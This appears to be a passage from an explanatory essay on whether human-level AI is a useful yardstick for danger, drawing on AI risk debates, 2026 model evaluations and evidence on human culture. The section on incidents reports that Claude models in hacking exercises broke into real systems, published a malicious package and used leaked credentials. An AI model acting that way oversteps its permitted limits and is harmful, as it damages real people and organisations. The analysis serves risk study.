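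Amodei also doubts that AI models single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models have a wide range of humanlike motivations, picked up from human writing. That makes a united population of models less likely. However, he expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, and he thinks some of their coherent behaviour could be destructive.

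The most common objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so they will keep each other in check. This has worked among humans. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* argues that nobody has ever taken over the world partly because, when one person gains too much of an advantage, others act together to reduce it.

Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate with each other, because the contest would then be between all the AIs and all the humans. That follows if every AI system is on the same side, but people who appeal to a balance of power usually doubt this premise and expect some capable AI systems to remain on the human side.

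No developer currently has most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, with Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI behind them. OpenAI's share was around 10 to 15 per cent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If one company's model turned hostile, the other companies together would have far more computing power than that company.

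The protection this offers depends on whether the models would go wrong independently. Suppose five companies of equal size each have a 10 per cent chance of producing a hostile model (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three of the five models are hostile is less than 1 per cent. If they all have the same cause, it is 10 per cent. The truth is probably in between, because the companies use similar methods and train on much of the same text. Hostile models from different companies would also have to cooperate, and how well AI systems can do that is an empirical question.

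### Firms and states as a test

Groups of people can already do far more than any individual, and the economist Glen Weyl calls such groups superintelligences. In a 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples. If such groups were dangerous merely because of their size and abilities, we should have seen the harm by now.

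Grace argues that the usual case for AI risk proves too much by going through it step by step with a company in place of the AI system. Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals that people have. A company that cared only about revenue might serve its owners well for a time while gathering the power to harm everyone else. A company's staff can also do things together that no individual can. The same reasoning implies that companies will take control of the future from humanity, yet most people see them as a manageable problem. Grace thinks anyone who makes the argument about AI needs to say what makes AI different.

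Large groups of people have been more dangerous in the past than the example of modern companies suggests. The East India Company, a business with shareholders, conquered much of India with a private army that grew to about a quarter of a million soldiers. States have done much worse. Amodei notes that people have worried about countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union dominating the world. Stopping Nazi Germany took an alliance of states and a world war. So large groups of ordinary people can cause catastrophes, although none has gained control of the whole world.

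Firms and states are limited partly because their members are people, who can refuse an order, leave, or tell the police. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian. In 1857 a large part of its army mutinied, and the next year the British government took over the Company's territories. Grace herself mentions this kind of limit as one possible reason corporations haven't destroyed the world.

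A workforce of AI copies might be less likely than a human one to report a crime. Suppose a company's 10,000 employees all know about a crime, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. If 10,000 identical copies all made the same decision, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting, the chance of silence would be 99.9 per cent. Real copies wouldn't be quite so uniform, because they would see different information and models behave differently in different situations. Developers could also train them to report crimes, in which case uniformity would help, because nearly every copy would report them.

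Human employees also depend on the society their company belongs to. They breathe the same air as everyone else and have relatives who work elsewhere. Weyl thinks digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He proposes building AI into human organisations rather than developing it separately. This would preserve some of the limits on firms, provided people kept jobs in which their refusal mattered.

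Unlike firms, AI systems have no legal rights of their own and can be switched off by their owners. Karnofsky expects a large population of copies to find a way around these disadvantages, but he describes his examples as speculative and gives them less weight than his general point that AI systems would be dangerous in large numbers.

Perfectly obedient copies would not revolt, but they would be dangerous in the hands of a dictator. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that an army of completely loyal robots would never rebel, and that a company staffed by them would never lose employees to a competitor. A dictator with enough of them would no longer need human soldiers and officials, whose refusal to cooperate has brought down many governments.

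## The view that human level is the wrong measure of danger

On the fourth view of the human comparison, we learn little about the harm a system could do from knowing how close it is to human level. In May 2017 WannaCry, a self-copying program with no general intelligence, locked computers in some 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Chess programs that no human can beat have done no such harm. People who hold this view think these cases are typical.

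Some critics of the human-level benchmark deny that humans are general. Others accept that they are but think "human level" is too vague to measure anything. The argument most relevant to danger is that harm depends on particular abilities, which AI systems gain at different times.

### Whether any mind can be general

The case against human generality often starts from the no free lunch theorem, the one Chollet cited against Yudkowsky. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns methods that look for a good option by trying options one at a time, never repeating one, and using the scores so far to decide what to try next. For any two such methods, $a_1$ and $a_2$,

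$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

- $f$ is one possible problem: a rule that gives each of a finite set of options a score from a finite list. The sum covers every such rule.
- $m$ is the number of options the method has tried.
- $d$ is a particular sequence of $m$ scores.
- $P$ is the chance that the method gets exactly that sequence of scores on that problem.

If every possible problem counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average. Suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one coin in six of the eight, no matter which boxes they choose or how they use the first result to pick the second.

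The theorem is correct, but real problems usually have patterns, and most of the arrangements it covers don't. For example, a prospector who finds gold in a stream is more likely to find more upstream than in a random field. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Yudkowsky quotes in MIRI's reply to Chollet, calls the theorem trivial and says that citing it to set limits on AI is "not a promising sign".

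Yudkowsky himself answered with the coin-tossing example, which uses Laplace's rule of succession. Over ten tosses, the rule gives some sequences a higher probability, and others a lower one, than a predictor that always gives heads a 50% chance. That predictor gives every sequence the same probability, 1 in 1,024. Laplace's rule raises the estimated chance of heads after each head, so it gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 10/11, or 1 in 11.

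| Heads and tails, in either direction | Number of sequences | Probability of each, 50-50 | Probability of each, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 9 and 1 | 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 110 |
| 8 and 2 | 90 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 495 |
| 7 and 3 | 240 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,320 |
| 6 and 4 | 420 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2,310 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2,772 |

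Laplace's rule assigns a higher probability than the 50-50 predictor to 112 of the 1,024 sequences and a lower one to the other 912. Each predictor's probabilities add up to one, so any predictor that assigns more to some sequences has to assign less to others. But the gains and losses are very unequal, which makes the rule an excellent choice in a world where some coins are biased. Its probability for ten heads is 93 times higher than the 50-50 predictor's, and its probability for any sequence is at most 2.7 times lower. Over 1,000 tosses, its worst loss grows only to a factor of about 25, while its best gain is a factor with 299 digits.

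The theorem therefore doesn't stop one learner from being more general than another in practice. It also applies to every possible machine, so it can't show that humans are a poor benchmark for machines in particular.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make a better case that humans are specialists. They argue that people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, which turned out to be hard for computers. Chess is hard for people but easy for computers, so even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, is good only by human standards. An ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better than he does.

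Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. No mind is good at everything at once, but they think a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

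That is true, but the fraction of possible problems is the wrong thing to count, as are the 912 sequences in the table, because what matters is how people do on problems that come up. Yudkowsky points out that people learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never had to do. He also expects that people given a console and an octopus-like robot could learn to control it. Humans are bad at chess, but they wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues say that writing such a program is not particularly difficult, which seems to weaken their own argument. Humans can build a tool for almost any task they are bad at, and that is a kind of generality that a list of their unaided skills would not include.

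They propose replacing the concept of AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited computing power does better when it uses that power on fewer tasks.

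The proposal still uses humans as a benchmark, because its definition requires a system to exceed them at the things they do. That definition is also more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Anyone worried about AGI would have more reason to worry about a system that could learn to beat people at politics and war as well as at chess. The paper does establish that usefulness doesn't require generality. Humans can be useful or harmful without being general in its strict sense, and so could a specialised AI.

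### Which human, with which tools, on which tasks

Even if humans are general enough to serve as a benchmark, someone still has to choose which humans to use. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the definitions used by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't specify whether they mean the best human at a task, a random one or an average one. They also describe definitions that avoid comparing abilities. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give an AI agent a job and see whether the employer, not knowing it is an AI, decides to hire it. He would call AI transformative once it could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. According to leaked documents, Microsoft and OpenAI at one point tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that is useful in a contract but doesn't help in judging danger.

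*The Relativity of AGI* formulates the complaint mathematically. It defines a system's generality as its average performance on a specified mix of tasks, within a specified budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. It argues that the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless both the mix and the budget are given.

The mix of tasks in a test can decide whether a system outscores a human, even when the abilities of both stay the same. In an invented example, a system completes 99 per cent of well-specified tasks, such as fixing a described fault in a program, and 40 per cent of open-ended ones, such as deciding what a charity should do next. A human professional completes 80 per cent and 70 per cent. The system leads by 84 per cent to 78 if three-quarters of the tasks are well specified, but the human leads by 73 to 55 if only a quarter are. Their scores are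 equal when about 61 per cent of the tasks are well specified. Fletcher and Khan suspect that existing tests lean towards well-specified tasks, while human intelligence shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is missing.

The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. If the label requires success on 95 per cent of tasks, and a system fails only on one rare kind that makes up just under 5 per cent, a slight increase in that kind means the system no longer qualifies. This is merely awkward for a definition, but a high average offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can use only the rare kind.

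These arguments count against a precise threshold, but much less against rough comparisons, because an adult is more capable than a toddler on any sensible mix of tasks. The choice of human also stops mattering for any task on which a system beats everyone. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, seems right that "the human level is an arbitrary point," as he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*. He and other early researchers expected machines to pass it without stopping.

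In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models were general, he says, though barely articulate. He would therefore say that AGI arrived years ago. If so, its arrival did no noticeable damage.

### Abilities that arrive separately

Researchers describe current AI systems as having a jagged profile, far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. Danger depends on this profile rather than on the overall level, because each route to catastrophe requires its own set of abilities. A terrorist who wants a pathogen may need an AI only for virology, and can supply the motive, the physical work and the money. An AI that wanted to take over a country by itself would need to plan over months, hide its plans, persuade people and recover from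 setbacks.

A system becomes dangerous by a given route when it gains the last ability that the route requires. This could happen long before the system matches an average adult at most things, as with the terrorist's assistant, or long after, if that last ability is hard to acquire.

One objection to this view is that AI abilities tend to rise together. Krakauer found that a single factor accounts for most of the differences between AI models' test scores, even after allowing for release dates. If dangerous abilities follow that factor, a model's overall level is a reasonable early warning of danger. Recent models allow a rough check of how far this holds.

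### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. These are some of the scores it lists:

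| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The tests in the table differ in difficulty, so a score of 58 per cent on one may be more impressive than 98 per cent on another, and uneven scores may not reflect uneven abilities. The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

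ARC-AGI-3 is the most informative of these tests for comparing the model with people, because it has a human baseline. Its games come with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level among the people who finished. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had predicted that machines would go on needing more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and it reports that this prediction was wrong.

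The two scores come from the same model in different set-ups. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With OpenAI's adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At OpenAI's low setting for reasoning effort, it scored 17.5 per cent without the adapter and 98 per cent with it. The difference is a strong example for people who say that "human level" depends on the tools allowed.

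ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even so, it writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". One reason for caution is that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the real world. Another, which follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence, is that counting actions measures how much practice the model had in each game but leaves out the enormous training that came before.

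The ability also arrived suddenly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two leading models of early 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent in July, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all above 97 per cent by November. Other recent models still score near the bottom, and results on the earlier ARC tests can be a poor guide to which ones will. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores 96.5 per cent on the first test and 81.7 per cent on the second, but 2.55 per cent on the third.

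Overall level is therefore a rough guide at best. From it, an observer in July could have concluded that GPT-5.6 was one of the strongest models available, but not that its successor would learn these games as efficiently as a person two months later. If a dangerous ability arrived in the same way, a developer who tested for it twice a year could miss the whole transition.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

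None of this means that these models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of July, was low. The evaluation group METR assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

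The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. This makes the criticisms more credible than the reassurance, since a company has little reason to allow criticism it could show to be wrong.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) found that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model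 could fully automate AI research.

A model that is safe only because of its weaknesses stops being safe once those weaknesses are gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for it.

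### When models broke into real systems

Weaknesses can also cause harm. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the exercises wrongly and left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products, as is normal in such tests.

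Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Once online, the model tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to do that, and a phone number to get the address. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

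The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this at face value, then reran the episode from various points with altered evidence. Making the internet look more real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness. It says the model explained away evidence that would have stopped it and continued its task despite the possible harm. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

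Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it. A human security tester would probably have phoned somebody first. These models could break into systems as well as a skilled professional, but had worse judgement than a cautious beginner about whether they should. That combination is more dangerous than ordinary human ability at both, and averaging the scores for skill and judgement would hide the danger.

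Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already disclosed a similar case, in which several of its models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the institute deliberately left the internet connected. Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and some of these actions affected real people and organisations.

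### What each view can claim from this record

Supporters of the second species argument can cite the phone number as evidence. Nobody told Mythos 5 to acquire money or accounts, but it sought both because they would help with its task, as Bostrom and Carlsmith would have predicted. The example is modest, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide evidence and no effort to avoid oversight.

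The record also contains some evidence for the view that human power comes from institutions. A sign-up form delayed one of the world's most capable hacking systems, and people tightened the tests after they discovered the incidents. But the form delayed the system only until it found another email provider, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records after OpenAI's disclosure. It missed the fourth and found it later while preparing files for METR.

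The incidents provide almost no evidence about large numbers of copies, because each run involved a single copy working alone.

Those who reject human level as a measure of danger can claim the most support from Anthropic's four incidents. All four came before anyone announced the AGI era and involved models that METR didn't trust with a research project of several weeks. A test for AGI would have given no warning of them. Anthropic's own checks before release, which did look at particular abilities and behaviours, gave no warning either. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Watching for particular dangers works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and this is the best remaining argument for monitoring general ability as well.

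### Safety frameworks and the human yardstick

AI companies have mostly adopted the ability-by-ability approach. Their safety frameworks list dangerous abilities and promise stronger precautions once a model passes a set threshold for any of them. But these thresholds are usually defined in terms of what people can do.

Many thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities concern help given to a novice. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at a model that gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making known threats. The threshold depends on how much more a person can do with the model than without it, so a model could reach it without matching any human expert.

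Companies care about novices because there are so many of them. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 novices and 10 experts want to make a weapon, and a model raises each novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 2 per cent and each expert's from 30 to 50 per cent. Each expert's chance rises by far more, but the model produces 19 extra successes among the novices and only 2 among the experts.

Other thresholds concern replacing a skilled worker. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for models as useful as giving each of its researchers a highly capable mid-career assistant. These thresholds again raise the question of which human to choose, because the models that match an entry-level researcher and a mid-career one may be several generations apart. The thresholds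 also become harder to test as models improve. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report from February, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By then, Anthropic's models had become too capable for its tests to measure, so the company's judgement of their abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

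Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes, since early thresholds were partly guesses, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the company that set it can change it.

The frameworks therefore don't use a single human level, in line with the critics, but they still compare models with people, which the critics oppose. This seems sensible, because the harm a model can do depends partly on what people could already do without it, and a measure that left people out would miss that.

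### Survival as the measure

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, by David Klotz, rejects ability as the measure and uses survival over geological time instead. By this standard, general intelligence is new and untested, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for some 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for around three billion.

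Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about 76 per cent of species died out, the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, once the dinosaurs had left room for them. Klotz also cites research showing that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction today, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

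Humans needed about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz argues that general intelligence gives a species the understanding to control its surroundings, and that the same understanding lets it disrupt them in ways it can't foresee. An AGI would have the same problem even if its goals exactly matched those of its makers.

The fossil evidence is weaker than it looks. More than 99 per cent of all species that have ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of them lacked general intelligence too, so horseshoe crabs are unusual survivors and don't represent unintelligent species in general. Horseshoe crabs are also a group of species, so the fair comparison is with a group such as primates or mammals, which go back tens or hundreds of millions of years. No animal with general intelligence was alive during any of the great extinctions, so those extinctions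 don't show whether it helps a species survive them. Klotz concedes that a more advanced intelligence might cope with an asteroid, but calls this speculative. It became a little less speculative in 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

The claim that only intelligence endangers the species that has it is also doubtful. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth, and some geologists think they set off an ice age that nearly froze the planet. People are now the main threat to the large-brained mammals, which fits the second species argument at least as well as it fits Klotz's.

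The argument about well-aligned AGI still holds after these replies, because it relies only on the last century of human history. People built weapons that could destroy their civilisation without anyone wanting that result, and a machine that made discoveries much faster would leave people less time to notice what those discoveries could do. Klotz wants to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that the risks are manageable before they build such a machine. Anthropic's August report wouldn't have met that standard, since METR agreed with its conclusion but didn't think the report's evidence could rule out misalignment.

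## What made humans powerful: evidence from apes, explorers and isolated societies

People began to spread out of Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago they lived in almost every land habitat outside Antarctica. Their genes changed little along the way, so a tropical species must have survived Arctic winters mainly through knowledge. Proponents of the second species argument credit this success to better brains, while critics credit it to culture. Researchers have tried to separate the two with experiments on apes, toddlers and students, and with historical cases in which clever people lacked the cultural knowledge they needed.

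### Two explanations

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, along with Steven Pinker, think humans live in a "cognitive niche" (a niche is the way of life that suits a species). Other animals have mental abilities that suit particular problems, such as remembering where they hid food. Humans can also improvise. They form a mental model of how things work, use it to invent a trap or to extract a poison from a local plant, and improve the invention as they see how well it works. Learning from others saves effort, because only one person has to work out each idea.

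In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and at reasoning about causes, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. They ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. The Inuit who lived there sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They speared seals through breathing holes hidden under snow, and strengthened short bows of driftwood and antler with a web of sinew. Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could work all this out alone. They think such knowledge builds up over generations, mostly through small changes, and that the people who use it often don't know why it works. In Fiji, for example, pregnant women avoid certain fish that can contain dangerous toxins. They agree on which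 fish to avoid but give quite different reasons.

Both sides agree that people reason and that they copy, and a single invention can support either account. In 1824 Jens Reimer, an Inuit hunter in West Greenland, wanted to steady his kayak so that he could shoot from it. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed. Then, reasoning by analogy with a European ship's rudder, he fixed a wooden plate to the stern, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied the plate badly and hid their crude versions below the waterline out of embarrassment. This accidental improvement made the invention useful.

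Boyd and colleagues also argue that copying doesn't help a population if its only advantage is that it takes less effort than learning alone. Suppose a local skill is worth 10 to anyone who has it, and working it out alone takes effort equivalent to 4 (both numbers are invented). Self-taught people gain 6 overall, while the first imitators gain nearly 10, so imitation spreads. But once most people are copying other imitators, some of them learn skills that suited an earlier climate or a different valley. The average imitator's gain falls until it reaches 6, the same as for self-taught people, which leaves the population no better off than before anyone imitated.

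Copying helps everyone only if it also improves knowledge. It can do this if people copy when a problem is hard and learn for themselves when it is easy, if each generation starts from the last one's best design, or if learners combine the best parts of what several successful people do.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, they should outperform them by a similar margin on every kind of mental task. If humans are specialised for culture, their lead should be largest on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children who could talk but were years away from school, because older children's scores would partly reflect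 what other people had taught them. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
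| Learning a solution by watching someone | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The averages fit the cultural account very well, but the social average relies heavily on one task. Herrmann and colleagues averaged three groups of social tasks, and one group had only a single task, learning by watching, which each participant tried three times. Without that group, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20. The lead is still clear, and learning by watching is the ability that matters most to the cultural account, but the average makes the social difference look broader than it was.

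The children also did better on several physical tasks that required inferring a hidden cause, such as what was making a noise. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be distinctively good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. If so, the results would support the cognitive niche hypothesis almost as well as the cultural one.

Equal scores on the physical tasks don't show that human and chimpanzee brains are equally good at physical reasoning. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of development ahead. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the tests. A chimpanzee's brain is at least twice as large as a macaque's or a baboon's. Either the extra brain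 size makes little difference to problems like these, or the tests are too easy to detect the difference.

### The puzzle box

Cumulative culture requires learners to build on earlier solutions, so learning one trick by watching isn't enough. Dean, Kendal and colleagues studied this process in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), using a box with three stages. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The animals could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could win increasingly attractive stickers.

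| Participants | Time with the box | Best stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees | 30 hours per group | 1 reached the third stage, 4 more the second |
| About 20 capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | None reached the third stage, 2 the second |
| 35 children aged three and four | 2.5 hours per group | 15 reached the third stage, 4 more the second |

Dean and colleagues also trained four female chimpanzees to open the box fully and let other chimpanzees watch them, but this hardly helped.

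The children treated the box as a shared activity. They instructed each other 23 times, for example by saying "push that button there", and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or monkey voluntarily gave away any food. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied what others did. None of this was true of 7 of the 8 children who never got a sticker. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity make cumulative culture possible.

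But they hadn't tested whether a child could open the box alone. A later experiment, described in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, tested this, and some children reached the final stage without help. So the chimpanzees may have failed partly because they were worse at solving the box, not only because they were worse at learning from each other. It is also uncertain whether teaching gave rise to cumulative culture or resulted from it, a question that *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses. People may have become good teachers because they already had complicated skills worth teaching.

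Chimpanzees have some ability to build on what they learn from others. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a slow way to get food from a box and then watched another chimpanzee use a faster one. Few switched until the experimenters made the old method much slower. Then most of those that had watched the skilled chimpanzee changed to a better method, and most later combined steps they had learned separately. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that wild chimpanzees developed their methods of cracking nuts and extracting honey in stages, although nobody saw this happen. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner says that cumulative culture in other species is extremely rare if it exists, but that the puzzle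 box results don't show that chimpanzees lack it entirely.

### Explorers who lacked local knowledge

Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 with two ships, 129 men and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and every man died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 with a crew of six. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and his whole crew survived. Boyd and colleagues infer that intelligence alone isn't enough to survive there, since Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to learn.

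The two expeditions differed in other ways. Franklin had to feed more than eighteen times as many people, in a region where the Inuit lived in small groups. His men had little reason to hunt seals while their stores lasted, and by the time they needed to, many were probably too ill to learn. Scurvy weakened them, and lead from their tinned food may have too.

Explorers have also died in places without the Arctic's cold. In 1854, Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 into the Darien forest in Panama, where the local Cuna people lived well. Strain's men ignored Cuna advice, failed to make working fish hooks and canoes, and poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna guides found the rest. Humans evolved as foragers in warm places, so if intelligence alone were enough to survive, it should have been enough there.

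These cases are good evidence that a group of intelligent adults can't replace local knowledge within months or even a couple of years, but they don't show that intelligence matters little when the knowledge is available. Amundsen had to recognise that the Netsilik knew more than he did and then master what they taught him, which no chimpanzee could have done.

### Skills that disappeared

In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in north-west Greenland. By custom, families buried the dead with their belongings. Explorers who spent the winters of 1853 and 1861 with the group reported that it had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. The Polar Inuit remembered that these tools had existed, but without them they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing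 tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Their population, which had been falling, then began to grow.

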